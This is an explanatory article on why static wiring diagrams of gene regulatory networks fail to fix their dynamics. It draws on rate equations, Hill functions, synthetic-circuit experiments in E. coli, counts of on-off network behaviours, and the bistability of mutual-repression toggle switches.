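# Why static wiring diagrams do not show the dynamics of feedback networks

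## What does a wiring diagram show, and what does it leave out?

In cell biology, a wiring diagram is a drawing of a regulatory network. Its nodes are genes, proteins and other molecules, and its arrows show which ones activate or inhibit which. Biologists use these diagrams to explain how a cell commits to dividing, how it responds to a hormone, or how a bacterium steers towards food. Many of the networks contain feedback loops, which are closed chains of influence through which a molecule affects its own level. The dynamics of a network are how its quantities change over time from a given starting point. The network may settle to constant levels, switch between two lasting states, oscillate, or respond to a change in its surroundings and then return to its earlier level.

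Biologists who build mathematical models have argued for decades that nobody can reliably infer the dynamics of a feedback network from its wiring diagram. A serious counterargument is that some conclusions do follow from the diagram alone. The same dispute now applies to language models, because researchers explain single outputs with attribution graphs. These diagrams show how active features (directions in a model's internal activity that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts) contributed to an output.

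### A drawing of three genes

In an example network of three genes, X activates Y, X and Y both activate Z, and Z inhibits X. A wiring diagram shows this as three circles, three pointed arrows and one line ending in a bar, the usual mark for inhibition.

*Improvement in model flexibility reveals signaling pathway in T cell responses*, a modelling study of immune cells, defines the arrows and barred lines in a wiring diagram. A pointed arrow from X to Y means that Y's production rate is an increasing function of X, and a barred line means that it is a decreasing function. The study treats the whole diagram as a hypothesis that data can refute. A missing arrow is part of that hypothesis because it means that one gene has no direct effect on another.

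Tyson and Novák (2010), in *Functional Motifs in Biochemical Reaction Networks*, write a drawing of this kind as an array of signs. For the three genes here the array is:

| | Effect of X | Effect of Y | Effect of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| on X | 0 | 0 | − |
| on Y | + | 0 | 0 |
| on Z | + | + | 0 |

Nine entries with three possible values each allow 3⁹ = 19,683 arrays. The drawing picks out one of them and holds no further information about the network. (Tyson and Novák put a minus sign in every diagonal place, on the assumption that proteins rarely activate themselves directly. That leaves 138 distinct three-part patterns once relabelled copies drop out.)

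The sign of a loop is easy to read from the diagram because a loop is positive if it has an even number of inhibitions and negative if it has an odd number. The route from X to Y to Z and back to X contains one inhibition, and so does the shorter route from X to Z and back, so both loops are negative. Two genes that inhibit each other form a positive loop, in which a rise in one lowers the other, and that fall lets the first rise further.

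A single arrow in a wiring diagram can stand for many chemical steps. In *Linear Control Theory for Gene Network Modeling*, the arrow from X to Y represents a sequence. The cell copies gene X into messenger RNA and makes protein from it, a signal converts the protein to its active form, the active protein binds to the control region of gene Y, and the cell then copies and translates Y. Tyson and Novák list other ways for one protein to activate another without acting through a gene, including blocking its breakdown, joining it in a complex and modifying it chemically. Some arrows don't represent a known mechanism. In *The art of modeling gene regulatory circuits*, Gómez-Schiavon, Montejano-Montelongo and colleagues (2024) point out that a link may be only a correlation found in data.

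Sometimes a diagram omits even the sign of an interaction. The *Path2Models* project converted 27,306 maps from KEGG, a large database of biochemical pathways, into a format for computer models. Some relations in the maps carried only a label such as "phosphorylation", the attachment of a phosphate group. Phosphorylation can raise or lower a protein's activity, so the project had to enter those signs as unknown, at least at first.

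### From an arrow to an equation

To get from a drawing to behaviour, a modeller writes a rate equation for each quantity, which gives how fast that quantity changes as a function of the others. The simplest case in Tyson, Chen and Novak (2003), in *Sniffers, buzzers, toggles and blinkers*, is a single arrow from a signal S to a response R. S might be the amount of a messenger RNA and R the amount of the protein that the cell makes from it:

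dR/dt = k0 + k1·S − k2·R

The term k0 is production that does not depend on the signal, k1·S is production due to the signal, and k2·R is removal, which speeds up as R accumulates. The numbers k0, k1 and k2 are parameters, and the diagram does not show them.

A steady state is a value at which nothing changes. Setting dR/dt to zero and solving for R gives

R_ss = (k0 + k1·S) / k2

Tyson and colleagues use k0 = 0.01, k1 = 1 and k2 = 5. With S = 1 the steady state is 1.01/5 = 0.202, and with S = 2 it is 0.402. The equation is equivalent to dR/dt = −k2·(R − R_ss), so R falls when it is above the steady state and rises when it is below. The steady state is therefore stable, meaning that R returns to it after a small disturbance. R's distance from the steady state halves every ln 2/k2, or about 0.14 time units.

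Dividing all three parameters by ten keeps the steady state at 0.202, but R takes ten times as long to reach it. Dividing only k2 by ten raises the steady state to 2.02. The arrow from S to R looks the same in every case.

For any positive values of the three parameters, though, R settles to a single level, which rises with S. We need measurements only to find that level and how quickly R reaches it. So a diagram with no feedback, plus a modest assumption about the form of the equation, can be enough to predict the kind of behaviour. Prediction becomes harder when responses are no longer proportional to their causes and the arrows form loops.

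### Thresholds, steepness and gain

Genes seldom respond in proportion to the proteins that control them. Modellers commonly describe the response with a Hill function. For an activator at concentration u it is

f(u) = (u/K)ⁿ / (1 + (u/K)ⁿ)

and for a repressor it is 1 / (1 + (u/K)ⁿ), the two forms that *Synthesizing genetic sequential logic circuit with clock pulse generator* uses to design artificial gene circuits. K is the concentration at which the response reaches half its maximum, so it acts as a threshold and reflects how tightly the protein binds. The exponent n sets the steepness. In the textbook derivation, which *Relationship between Decimal Hill Coefficient, Intermediate Processes, and Mesoscopic Fluctuations* goes through, n is the number of molecules that must bind before the gene turns on.

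The exponent n determines how steeply the response rises. If the activator rises from half of K to twice K, the response goes from 33% to 67% of its maximum with n = 1, and from 6% to 94% with n = 4. Some real responses are much steeper. Tyson and Novák (2022), in *Time-keeping and decision-making in the cell cycle*, cite a measurement by Yang and Ferrell of an effective exponent of 32 for one step in the control of cell division. With that exponent, increasing the activator from 10% below the threshold to 10% above it raises the response from about 3% to about 95% of its maximum.

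The gain of a step measures how strongly a small relative change in one quantity changes the next. For the activating Hill function, the gain is n / (1 + (u/K)ⁿ). With n = 4, a 1% rise in the activator raises the output by nearly 4% when the activator is scarce, by 2% when it is at the threshold K, and by only about 0.05% when it is at three times K. The same arrow can therefore represent a strong effect or almost none, depending on the activator's level. The gain around a whole loop is the product of the gains of its steps.

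### What the three-gene drawing omits

With these pieces the drawing of X, Y and Z becomes three equations. Write h for an activating Hill function, with a separate K and n for each arrow:

dX/dt = bX / (1 + (Z/K1)ⁿ¹) − dX·X

dY/dt = bY·h(X) − dY·Y

dZ/dt = bZ·h(X)·h(Y) − dZ·Z

Each b is a maximum rate of production and each d is a rate of removal. With three of each, four thresholds and four exponents, the model has fourteen parameters. A convenient choice of units removes four. The other ten must be measured or guessed, because the diagram doesn't give any of their values.

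The third equation also depends on a choice that the diagram does not specify. Multiplying h(X) by h(Y) means that Z needs both activators (an AND rule). If either activator is enough (an OR rule), the product is replaced by h(X) + h(Y) − h(X)·h(Y). If X is plentiful and Y is scarce, with h(X) = 0.9 and h(Y) = 0.1, Z's production runs at 9% of its maximum under the AND rule and 91% under the OR rule. *Path2Models* ran into this problem on a large scale, because the KEGG maps contained enough information to draw interaction graphs but not to write rules for inputs that act together. The rule can also change without a new mechanism. *Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs* adds two Hill terms and obtains different logic gates from one diagram by tuning the strengths of the two inputs.

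The diagram leaves out delays as well. Copying a gene and building a protein take time, so production now may depend on how much X there was earlier. That paper on delay equations includes the lag explicitly by replacing X at the present time with X at an earlier time. The diagram also doesn't show how much of each molecule the cell contains at the start. In the one-arrow example, the starting amount made no difference in the end because R always reached the same level. It makes a lasting difference in a bistable network, which has two stable steady states under the same conditions and settles into one or the other depending on its history.

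Whether a network is bistable can depend on a parameter. Tyson and Novák simulated two proteins that inhibit each other, using a number σ for the steepness of their responses. At σ = 7, the pair had two stable steady states for signals between 0.08 and 0.46. Lowering σ narrowed that range, and below a σ of about 5 it vanished, leaving one steady state for every signal. A parameter value at which the kind of behaviour changes is called a bifurcation. Tyson and Novák note that the exact figures depend on the other parameters in their model. The two barred lines in the drawing are the same on either side of the bifurcation.

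### The argument from Tyson and Lazebnik

The best-known general statement of the case comes from Tyson and colleagues. They observe that diagrams of molecular networks look strikingly like the wiring diagram of an electronic gadget, and they ask whether biologists could analyse these networks as an electrical engineer would. They argue that the dynamics are "impossible to understand by intuitive reasoning alone", and that diagrams and informal arguments "lack the precision necessary for a quantitative and reliable understanding". They want more exact diagrams with equations attached, and most of their review works through small networks in this way. In the abstract of a talk, *A Dynamical Paradigm for Molecular Cell Biology*, Tyson (2026) again holds that the mechanisms are much too complex for informal, intuitive reasoning.

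A year before that review, Lazebnik (2002) made a similar case as satire in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* Lazebnik imagines biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components. They buy a large supply of working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time to see what stops the music. They end up with a complete catalogue of parts and connections. This may be enough if one part has burnt out, since someone can spot the blackened component and replace it. But an old radio can also fail because several of its tunable components are out of tune, which changes neither their appearance nor their connections.

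An engineer could fix that radio, and would use a diagram just as static as the biologist's. Lazebnik says the engineer's diagram differs because it follows fixed rules, so every trained reader understands it the same way, and because it gives the key parameters of each part, such as the capacity of a capacitor. He is therefore criticizing drawings without numbers or agreed symbols, and he leaves open how much a careful reader can learn from a drawing with signs alone. His essay is also an analogy and offers no test. Lazebnik admits that the radio story may exaggerate the weakness of purely experimental work, and adds that the real radio stayed broken, in part because its circuit diagram was lost.

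### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Both texts mix claims that call for different evidence. One claim is that the diagram lacks information, as the mistuned radio and the choice between AND and OR illustrate. If this is right, even a clever reader cannot work out the behaviour from the drawing alone, and the remedy is to measure parameters. The biologist Briscoe, quoted in *Self-Organization and Genomic Causality in Models of Morphogenesis*, makes the point without appealing to human weakness, saying that an emphasis on connections "underplays the dynamics and quantitative aspects of a system".

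A different claim is that the diagram contains the information but people cannot work it out. The phrase "intuitive reasoning alone" suggests this, and Lazebnik also relies on it when he remarks that a human brain can keep track of only so many variables. In that case, the remedy is calculation. *Models in biology* (Gunawardena, 2014) describes a model as a logical machine for deducing conclusions from assumptions, which is useful even when every assumption has already been stated.

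The drawing may also be wrong or incomplete, and Gómez-Schiavon and colleagues warn that it may omit the interactions responsible for a behaviour. In *PERIOD–TIMELESS Interval Timer May Require an Additional Feedback Loop*, Kuczenski, Hong and colleagues (2007) modelled the fruit fly's daily clock in detail and concluded that it probably contains a positive feedback loop beyond the known ones. Even one arrow can change the behaviour. When Tyson and Novák added a single missing inhibition to a model of cell division in frog eggs, its graded response became bistable. When an interaction is missing from the drawing, neither better measurements of the ones already drawn nor faster computers would help.

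Published evidence does not always show why a proposed network fails to behave as expected. *A Boolean Model of the Gene Regulatory Network* simulated a network that earlier researchers had proposed for the development of the brain's cortex, treating every gene as either on or off. The simulation followed the expected course at the back of the cortex every time, but at the front only 38% of the time. The paper concludes that intuition about feedback networks can be unreliable. That is a fair reading, but it could equally be that the proposed network lacked an interaction, or that the on-off rules, which the modellers had to supply, were wrong.

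The later sections apply cleaner tests. If two networks share a diagram but behave differently, the diagram lacks information needed to predict their behaviour. If a behaviour follows from the diagram for all parameter values and people still predict it wrongly, their reasoning is at fault. If no parameter values, rules or delays can make the network in the diagram reproduce the cell's behaviour, the diagram is wrong.

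## Can networks with the same diagram behave differently?

The most direct test is to build many small networks from the same few parts and compare the ones that share a diagram. Guet, Elowitz and colleagues did this in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in *Combinatorial Synthesis of Genetic Networks* (2002). They used three genes, lacI, tetR and cI, whose proteins control other genes. They placed one of five promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene, in front of each gene. The LacI protein represses two of these promoters, TetR represses one, and CI represses one and activates another. Five choices for each of three genes allow 5³ = 125 networks.

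The inputs were two chemicals: IPTG, which disables LacI, and aTc, which disables TetR. The output was a green fluorescent protein, and CI represses its gene. Guet and colleagues grew each clone with neither chemical, with each one alone and with both, and recorded how brightly it glowed. Many clones behaved like logic circuits. A NOR circuit glows only when both chemicals are absent, a NAND circuit glows unless both are present, and a NOT IF circuit glows when one particular chemical is present without the other.

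Sequencing 30 clones with varied behaviour, from a screen of more than 250 colonies in each of two host strains, revealed 13 different wiring diagrams. Two of the clones, D038 and D052, shared a diagram. In D038, TetR represses its own gene and lacI, LacI represses cI, and CI represses the fluorescent protein. D052 has the same chain with LacI and TetR swapped. In one host strain, D038 was a NOT IF circuit, glowing with aTc alone, while D052 was a NOR circuit.

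Conversely, D016 and D052 had different diagrams but were NOR circuits in both strains. Guet and colleagues concluded that "connectivity of a network does not uniquely determine its behavior".

The assembly method introduced mutations, which changed the behaviour of at least three of the networks. In eight pairs of sequenced clones, both clones carried exactly the same three promoters, but in three of those pairs they behaved differently. To check whether mutations explained their main examples, the researchers rebuilt those networks from scratch. All five new copies of D016 and six of seven new copies of D052 were NOR circuits, while five of seven new copies of D038 were NAND circuits.

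D038 behaved as NAND rather than NOT IF in this check because the rebuilt networks went into the other host strain, which has its own lacI gene on its chromosome that supplies extra LacI. The rebuilding therefore confirms that D038 and D052 differ, but in a strain whose chromosomal lacI gene is missing from the diagram.

### Why the two networks differed

The comparison is cleaner in the strain without its own lacI gene, where we can work out what each network should do. In D038 with no chemicals, TetR keeps LacI scarce, so the cell makes CI and stays dark. Adding aTc disables TetR, so LacI accumulates and shuts off cI, and the cell glows. Adding IPTG as well disables LacI, and the cell goes dark again. These predictions match the experiment. In D052 the roles of LacI and TetR are swapped, so it should glow with IPTG alone.

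| Chemicals added | D038, observed | D052, expected as mirror image | D052, expected if a little TetR shuts off cI | D052, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | dark | dark | glows | glows |
| aTc | glows | dark | dark | dark |
| IPTG | dark | glows | glows | dark |
| both | dark | dark | dark | dark |

Guet and colleagues could explain part of the discrepancy with one parameter, the amount of repressor needed to shut off a promoter, which is lower for TetR than for LacI in D052. The small amount of TetR that D052 makes could therefore be enough to shut off cI, so the cells would glow with no chemicals present. Adding IPTG should then raise TetR further and keep the cells glowing, but the real cells went dark.

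Kim and Tidor (2003) showed in *Limitations of Quantitative Gene Regulation Models* that no choice of parameters can remove this conflict within the usual kind of model. They left the equations open apart from assuming that the cell is well mixed, that proteins act only on their known promoters, that regulation occurs only when the cell copies a gene, and that each rate either always rises or always falls as the relevant concentration rises. Under those assumptions, IPTG can raise D052's fluorescence or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. Adding random fluctuations did not resolve the conflict either. In 500 simulations with parameters varying over a thousandfold range, IPTG never raised CI significantly.

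Kim and Tidor suggest from modelling that the diagram lacks an interaction. Guet and colleagues had tagged the three regulatory proteins so that the cell would break them down quickly. If IPTG raises production of LacI and TetR enough to saturate the machinery that degrades tagged proteins, CI would last longer, accumulate and turn off the fluorescence. Guet and colleagues listed other possible hidden effects, including DNA looping and transcription that continues from one gene into the next.

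So the best-known pair in this experiment is weaker evidence for missing parameters than it first appears. A difference in thresholds alone could make D052 behave differently from D038, as the fourth column shows, but the resulting circuit would glow whenever aTc is absent. The NOR circuit that Guet and colleagues observed probably requires another arrow in the diagram.

### A pattern without feedback

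D038 and D052 each contain a feedback loop, because one protein represses its own gene. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs*, studied the bi-fan, a pattern with no loop, in which genes X and Y each regulate both Z and W. The bi-fan is common in the gene networks of yeast and *E. coli*, and some biologists had suggested that recurring patterns like it act as standard parts, like logic gates in electronics.

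Ingram and colleagues modelled the bi-fan with about 30 rate equations describing how proteins bind to DNA, how each gene is transcribed and translated, and how the mRNA and protein decay. They compared five variants under constant inputs, simultaneous one-hour pulses, and pulses in which one input followed the other. Outputs differed between variants in how strongly they responded, how steeply they rose and when they peaked. In one variant, the two outputs reproduced the two inputs.

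Some of these comparisons are of little use for judging wiring diagrams with signs, because three of the variants mix activation and inhibition and would look different in a drawing with pointed and barred arrows. A more useful comparison is between two variants whose four arrows are all activating, one with an AND rule at its target genes and the other with an OR rule. When only one constant input was on, the AND variant stayed off and the OR variant responded.

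Ingram and colleagues chose those two rules when they wrote the equations, so the opposite responses are no surprise, and they say that most of the variation they found was to be expected. The earlier three-gene example had feedback loops, but this comparison shows that the choice of rule matters even without feedback. Someone who measured every rate would still need to find out how the activators combine to know which rule applies.

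In another model, protein A blocks the target gene if it binds before protein B, but if B has already bound, the gene cannot turn on without A. The usual symbols, a pointed arrow for activation and a barred arrow for repression, cannot express A's role.

The signed arrows do carry information. A gene with two inputs has sixteen possible on-off rules, but only AND and OR remain if the arrows show that both inputs matter and neither ever reduces the output. The bi-fan drawing doesn't specify which of these two rules each target gene follows, and a small mark at each one would fix this part of the drawing.

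### Counting the behaviours that a diagram allows

Payne and Wagner (2015), in *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, extended the question to every three-gene network in an on-off model. Each gene has a table that gives its next state for each of the network's eight possible states. The three tables have 24 entries in total, each on or off, so there are 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) possible circuits. Payne and Wagner sorted these into 104 diagrams according to which genes affect which.

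Payne and Wagner defined a function as a starting state paired with the constant state the circuit reaches from it. They also counted combinations of these pairs, since one circuit may reach different final states from different starting states. This gave 32,399 possible functions. Each diagram could perform between 12 and 28,990 of them, and 77% of the functions could be performed by more than one diagram. The relation between diagram and behaviour is therefore many-to-many. They conclude that one generally cannot infer function from structure or structure from function.

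By their count, the median diagram allows 994 functions and rules out about 97% of the total. The diagram that allows 28,990 has all nine possible arrows, so it shows only that every gene affects every gene. However, a diagram reveals little about whether a particular starting state can lead to a particular final state, because the average pair of states is possible in 89% of the diagrams.

The arrows in this study also have no signs, and Payne and Wagner note that adding them could reduce some diagrams to fewer than 12 functions. In a ring of three genes, where X acts on Y, Y on Z and Z on X, the signs determine whether any state is constant. Each gene either copies or reverses the state of the gene before it. If the number of reversals is even, exactly two of the eight states are constant, and each gene is on in one and off in the other. If the number is odd, no state is constant.

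The ring's 12 functions are the total across four positive versions of it, each with a different arrangement of signs. Each version has three functions: staying in one of its constant states, staying in the other, and the combination of the two. A negative ring has none. The signs fully specify this on-off network, because each gene has only one input and needs no rule for combining inputs.

### A different definition of function

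Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, reply that structure says much more if we ask a more general question. They took the same 104 diagrams and the same kind of on-off model, but they did not ask which genes end up on. They asked how the eight states divide into basins, which are groups of starting states that lead to the same final state or repeating cycle. They measured the division with the basin entropy,

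S = −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ

where sᵢ is the fraction of all states in basin i. If every starting state leads to the same outcome, S is 0. A positive ring of three genes has two basins with one state each and two with three states each, so S = ¼ ln 8 + ¾ ln(8/3), or about 1.26. They also counted how many different cycle lengths each diagram can produce.

The feed-forward loop, in which X regulates Y and both regulate Z, has a basin entropy of 0 under all 128 possible sets of rules. This is because no gene regulates X, so X has a fixed value, Y settles, and then Z does. The ring can produce cycles of one, two, three or six steps, depending on its rules. Across the 104 diagrams, those with a feed-forward loop and no three-gene feedback loop tended to have low entropy and few cycle lengths for their number of arrows. Diagrams with feedback loops and no feed-forward loop tended to have higher entropy and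 more cycle lengths.

The disagreement with Payne and Wagner largely disappears when we compare their results for the feed-forward loop. Payne and Wagner credit it with 64 functions, because any of the eight starting states can lead to any of the eight final states if the rules are right. Ahnert and Fink find that, whatever the rules, all starting states lead to the same final state. The diagram fixes the number of final states and the rules determine which one it is. (Mathematicians have proved theorems linking structure to behaviour for rate equations too.)

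A biologist can learn from the drawing that the feed-forward loop cannot hold a memory of its past, at least in this model, but not whether Z will be on. The cycle lengths may differ in a real cell, where genes don't all update at the same instant as they do in the model.

Ahnert and Fink offer evidence that their measures matter in nature. In three molecular networks from animals and the nervous system of a worm, patterns with high basin entropy tended to be rare. The correlation was −0.79 for changes from one pattern to the next across 13 patterns. The result may indicate that evolution selects against networks with fragmented basins, but it does not test whether anyone could predict the behaviour of a particular network.

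### When only the numbers change

On-off models contain no reaction rates, so they cannot show how much a network's behavior depends on its parameters once the signs and rules are known. To study this, Chakraborty, Rengaswamy and Raman (2026), in *UNified FramewOrk for reguLatory Dynamics (UNFOLD)*, gave every arrow a sign and every gene the same AND rule, so that only the parameters could vary within a diagram. They then simulated all 16,038 three-gene networks in which the input gene can influence the output gene.

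Chakraborty and colleagues ran each network with up to 30,000 sets of parameters. Thresholds varied over a thousandfold range, protein lifetimes over a hundredfold range, and the Hill exponent from 1 to 4. They let each circuit settle, raised the input tenfold and recorded the output over time. About 190 million circuits had a suitable steady state to start from. A clustering program sorted their responses by shape into 20 types, including steady rises, steady falls, peaks followed by decay, and oscillations.

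Every network produced at least two types of response, and some produced 17. Different networks also produced the same type of response, with a median of 60 networks doing so when the parameters were held fixed.

The 20 types are narrowly defined, however. "Linear growth" and "exponential growth to saturation" count as separate functions, though a slow rise may look linear because the recording ends before it levels off. With broader categories, 21.8% of the networks only ever rose or fell in a single phase, whatever the parameters, while 53% could produce every category of response except oscillation. Within the ranges sampled, the diagram and the AND rule were therefore enough to predict the broad kind of response for only a substantial minority of networks.

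These percentages probably understate some behaviours, because Chakraborty and colleagues discarded circuits that were already oscillating before the input changed and any response that a network showed for fewer than 10 of 10,000 parameter sets.

### The same test in living cells

Santos-Moreno, Tasiudi and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness and innovation in synthetic genotype networks*, returned to *E. coli* with parts they could adjust more finely. Their networks have three nodes, orange, blue and green, which repress one another through short guide RNAs that direct a blocking protein to chosen sites on the DNA. The sugar arabinose turns on the orange node. In the starting network, orange represses blue and green, and blue represses green. Blue keeps green low when there is little arabinose, and orange keeps it low when there is a lot. Green is therefore highest at intermediate levels,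 so a gradient of arabinose produces a green stripe.

Adding a repression from green to blue makes the diagram symmetrical, and all the networks the team first built with this diagram produced a blue stripe. A mathematical model predicted that stronger repression of green, with suitable promoters for blue and green, would restore the green stripe without changing the diagram. The team built that version, and the green stripe appeared. This is a clearer demonstration than D038 and D052 because the networks have the same named nodes as well as the same arrows, and the team had used the model to identify the responsible parameters in advance.

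Another of their green-stripe networks, which has the same three starting repressions plus one from green to orange, changed more. It oscillated when the blue node had a stronger promoter. The team measured the stripe in a plate reader and the oscillation in a microfluidic device that kept the bacteria growing continuously, so the growth conditions differed as well as the promoter. Networks with four, five and six repressions all produced blue stripes, so different diagrams also gave the same result.

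Guet and colleagues had asked whether a single model, with one set of parameters for the parts, could account for their whole library. Santos-Moreno and colleagues built a model that came close to doing this for their own parts. Each promoter and guide RNA kept the same parameter values in every network, and the model correctly predicted the behavior of networks not used to fit it. They then used it to simulate all 1,873,152 networks that their parts could form. About 10% gave a green stripe, 10% a blue stripe and 80% neither.

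The diagram still limited which patterns a network could produce in these simulations. Stripes required a feed-forward loop with conflicting effects, like the one in the starting network. Only diagrams in which blue and green repress each other could produce either colour of stripe, depending on the parameters.

### What is typical of a wiring

Researchers often lack the measurements needed to build such a model of a larger network, but they can draw parameters at random many times and look for behaviour that recurs. *Topological signatures in regulatory network enable phenotypic heterogeneity* applied this method to a 33-node network from small cell lung cancer, using a million sets of parameters. An on-off model of the same wiring had four main states. The 20 most common steady states in the random models each matched one of those four at 31 or more of the 33 nodes, and together they made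 up 54% of all the steady states found. There are 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, possible on-off patterns, so the fact that 20 of them account for more than half of the steady states is strong evidence that the wiring shapes the outcome.

*Decoding the mechanisms underlying cell-fate decision-making during stem cell differentiation* compared a network that maintains stem cells with 20 scrambled versions that kept each gene's number of incoming and outgoing links. Under random parameters, the real network repeatedly produced a set of gene states that agreed with experiments, but none of the scrambled versions did. They more often had a single stable state, oscillated, or behaved chaotically.

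Both results concern what is common across many sets of parameters, but a cell has only one set at a time. In the lung cancer network, 46% of the steady states lay outside the 20 most common, so the state of a particular cell is uncertain even when the wiring strongly favors some states.

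## When does a positive feedback loop act as a switch?

Two genes that repress each other can act as a switch, because either protein can stay plentiful by keeping the other scarce. Whether the network has two stable states depends on quantities that the wiring diagram omits.

In suitable units, the rate equations are

dx/dt = a/(1 + yⁿ) − x

dy/dt = a/(1 + xⁿ) − y

Here a is the highest rate at which either gene can produce its protein, and n is the Hill exponent. In the units used here, every threshold and every removal rate equals 1.

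### One steady state or three

At a steady state, x(1 + yⁿ) = a and y(1 + xⁿ) = a. With n = 1, subtracting one equation from the other gives x = y, so x² + x = a, which has exactly one positive solution for every a. Raising a from 3 to 100 increases both protein levels from 1.30 to 9.51, but they remain equal.

With n = 2, the same subtraction gives (x − y)(1 − xy) = 0, so either x = y, as before, or xy = 1. In the first case x³ + x = a, and in the second x + y = a. Two different positive numbers whose product is 1 add up to more than 2, so the two levels can differ only if a is above 2.

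| n | a | Stable steady states (x, y) | Unstable steady state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | (1.30, 1.30) | none |
| 2 | 1.5 | (0.86, 0.86) | none |
| 2 | 3 | (2.62, 0.38) and (0.38, 2.62) | (1.21, 1.21) |

The wiring diagram is the same in all three rows. In the last row, whichever protein starts at the higher level ends up at 2.62, even if the initial difference is tiny.

The gain around the loop explains the difference. Suppose x drifts 1% above a steady state. The level towards which y moves then falls by n·xⁿ/(1 + xⁿ) per cent, which raises the level towards which x moves. If the product of the two gains is below 1, the change that returns to x is smaller than the original drift, and the network goes back to the steady state. If the product is above 1, the drift grows.

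With n = 1, each gain is x/(1 + x) or y/(1 + y), which is always below 1, so the loop cannot amplify a disturbance. With n = 2, the loop gain at the balanced state is 0.73 when a = 1.5 and 1.42 when a = 3. At the two lopsided states for a = 3, it is only 0.44, because the scarce protein is so far below its threshold that small changes in it have little effect. A loop can therefore be positive by its signs and still not be a switch. This pair of genes is bistable only if the loop gain exceeds 1 at the balanced state.

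### How far the n = 1 result reaches

François and Hakim (2004), in *Design of genetic networks with specified functions by evolution in silico*, also note that mutual repression with simple saturating kinetics does not produce a switch. They then used a computer to search for other designs, starting with about 100 two-gene networks. In each of roughly 100 generations, the program copied the networks with random changes to their rates and reactions, then kept the half that came closest to having two stable states.

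In one design that appeared often, protein A represses gene b, while protein B binds to A to form a complex that cannot repress anything. This design works as a switch with simple rate equations and no steep Hill function. A still lowers B and B still lowers A, so a diagram that shows only signs would have the same two barred lines as before. A reader would need to know that one line stands for binding between proteins.

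*Stochastic Simulations of Genetic Switch Systems* reports more exceptions, all with n = 1. Ordinary rate equations give bistability if the two repressors bind each other, or if the cell can degrade a repressor while it is bound to the DNA. If instead the two repressors cannot occupy the DNA at the same time, the rate equations give no bistability, but random fluctuations in the number of molecules still produce two distinct states.

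States that depend on fluctuations behave differently from those of an ordinary bistable switch. According to *Genetic Toggle Switch in the Absence of Cooperative Binding* (2015), the average time between spontaneous flips grows exponentially with system size when repressors bind cooperatively (n above 1), but not when they bind singly. So n = 1 rules out a switch in the equations above, but a biologist has to check the mechanism before applying this to a real pair of genes.

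### Saddle-node bifurcations and hysteresis

As *a* passes 2, the balanced state becomes unstable and two new stable states branch off from it. This is called a pitchfork bifurcation, and *Exploring the Mechanisms of Differentiation, Dedifferentiation, Reprogramming and Transdifferentiation* describes the same split in a model of how cells choose their type. The pitchfork bifurcation requires the two genes to be exactly alike, which real genes are not.

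Suppose instead that y's maximum production rate stays at 3 while an experimenter slowly raises x's rate, a₁, from a low value. At first x is scarce, and it rises gradually to 0.67 as a₁ approaches 3.54. At that point the stable state with scarce x meets the unstable state and both disappear, in what is called a saddle-node bifurcation. The only steady state left has plentiful x, so x jumps to 3.34.

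When a₁ is lowered back below 3.54, x stays high until a₁ reaches 2.70. There the high state meets the unstable state, and x drops from 1.82 to 0.32. For any a₁ between 2.70 and 3.54, the level of x depends on whether a₁ arrived from above or below. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

A system with hysteresis turns on abruptly as its input rises, and turns off only when the input falls to a lower level. A Hill function with a very large exponent also turns on abruptly, but it turns off at the same input level at which it turned on. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to measure the response both as the input rises and as it falls.

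### One-way switches and toggles

In the worked example both thresholds lie at values of a₁ that an experimenter could reach. Tyson and colleagues distinguish this kind of switch, which they call a toggle, from a one-way switch that never turns off once it is on. Their example of a one-way switch is mutual activation. A protein R activates an enzyme E, and the active enzyme, E_P, increases the production of R:

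dR/dt = k0·E_P(R) + k1·S − k2·R

S is the signal, and E_P(R) is the active fraction of the enzyme, which rises steeply as R passes 0.2. With the parameters used, R has two stable levels when there is no signal, 0 and 0.38, with an unstable one at 0.2 between them. Raising S past about 10.1 removes the low state, and R jumps from 0.15 to 0.49. If the signal then disappears, R falls only to 0.38, because the active enzyme sustains production by itself. In the equations, R would switch off only if S fell to −8.8, which cannot happen because a signal cannot be negative.

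In the toggle model, R inhibits E, and E speeds up the removal of R. Only the signal produces R, so R must fall to zero when the signal does, and the switch always resets. The switch turns on at about twice the signal level at which it turns off.

The equations don't support a rule that mutual activation gives one-way switches and mutual inhibition gives toggles. Halving k0 in the mutual activation model, from 0.4 to 0.2, moves the two thresholds to about 7.5 and 13.0. Both are now positive, so the one-way switch has become a toggle. At k0 = 0.05 the model has a single steady state for every signal, so it doesn't act as a switch. The difference between one-way switches and toggles matters in biology because some changes in a cell should be irreversible. Tyson and colleagues mention programmed cell death and the maturation of frog eggs in response to the hormone progesterone. Their examples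 of toggles include the genes bacteria use to digest lactose.

### A switch built from the equations

In *Construction of a genetic toggle switch in Escherichia coli*, Gardner, Cantor and Collins (2000) built a pair of genes that repress each other in living bacteria. They designed it using the two equations at the start of this section, but gave each gene its own production rate and exponent. In their model, for the pair to act as a switch, at least one exponent must exceed 1 and the two production rates must be reasonably balanced.

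They made six versions on plasmids, which are small rings of DNA. All six used LacI as one repressor. The other was a heat-sensitive form of CI in the four pTAK plasmids and TetR in the two pIKE plasmids. Within each family, the plasmids differed in one gene's ribosome binding site, a short stretch of DNA that controls how much protein the cell makes from that gene. Cells made a green fluorescent protein when the promoter that LacI represses was active, so their glow showed which repressor was dominant.

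Gardner and colleagues grew the bacteria for six hours with IPTG to disable LacI, and all of them glowed. Five hours after the IPTG was washed away, five of the six versions of the toggle were still glowing. The sixth, pIKE105, had gone dark, as had a control plasmid without the toggle. Next they disabled the second repressor for seven hours, with heat for the pTAK plasmids and with aTc for the pIKE plasmids. This turned the glow off, and the five working toggles stayed dark for five and a half hours after conditions returned to normal. In a longer test of one version, pTAK117, two groups of cells from a single culture stayed in opposite states for 22 hours in the same medium.

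pIKE105, the only one of the six versions that failed, has the same repressors, promoters and arrows as pIKE107, which is bistable. Gardner and colleagues think the production rates in pIKE105 were probably out of balance, because TetR is a less efficient repressor than CI and the gene opposing it was still too strong. Unbalanced rates have the same effect in the worked example, where setting x's rate to 4 while y's is 3 leaves only one steady state.

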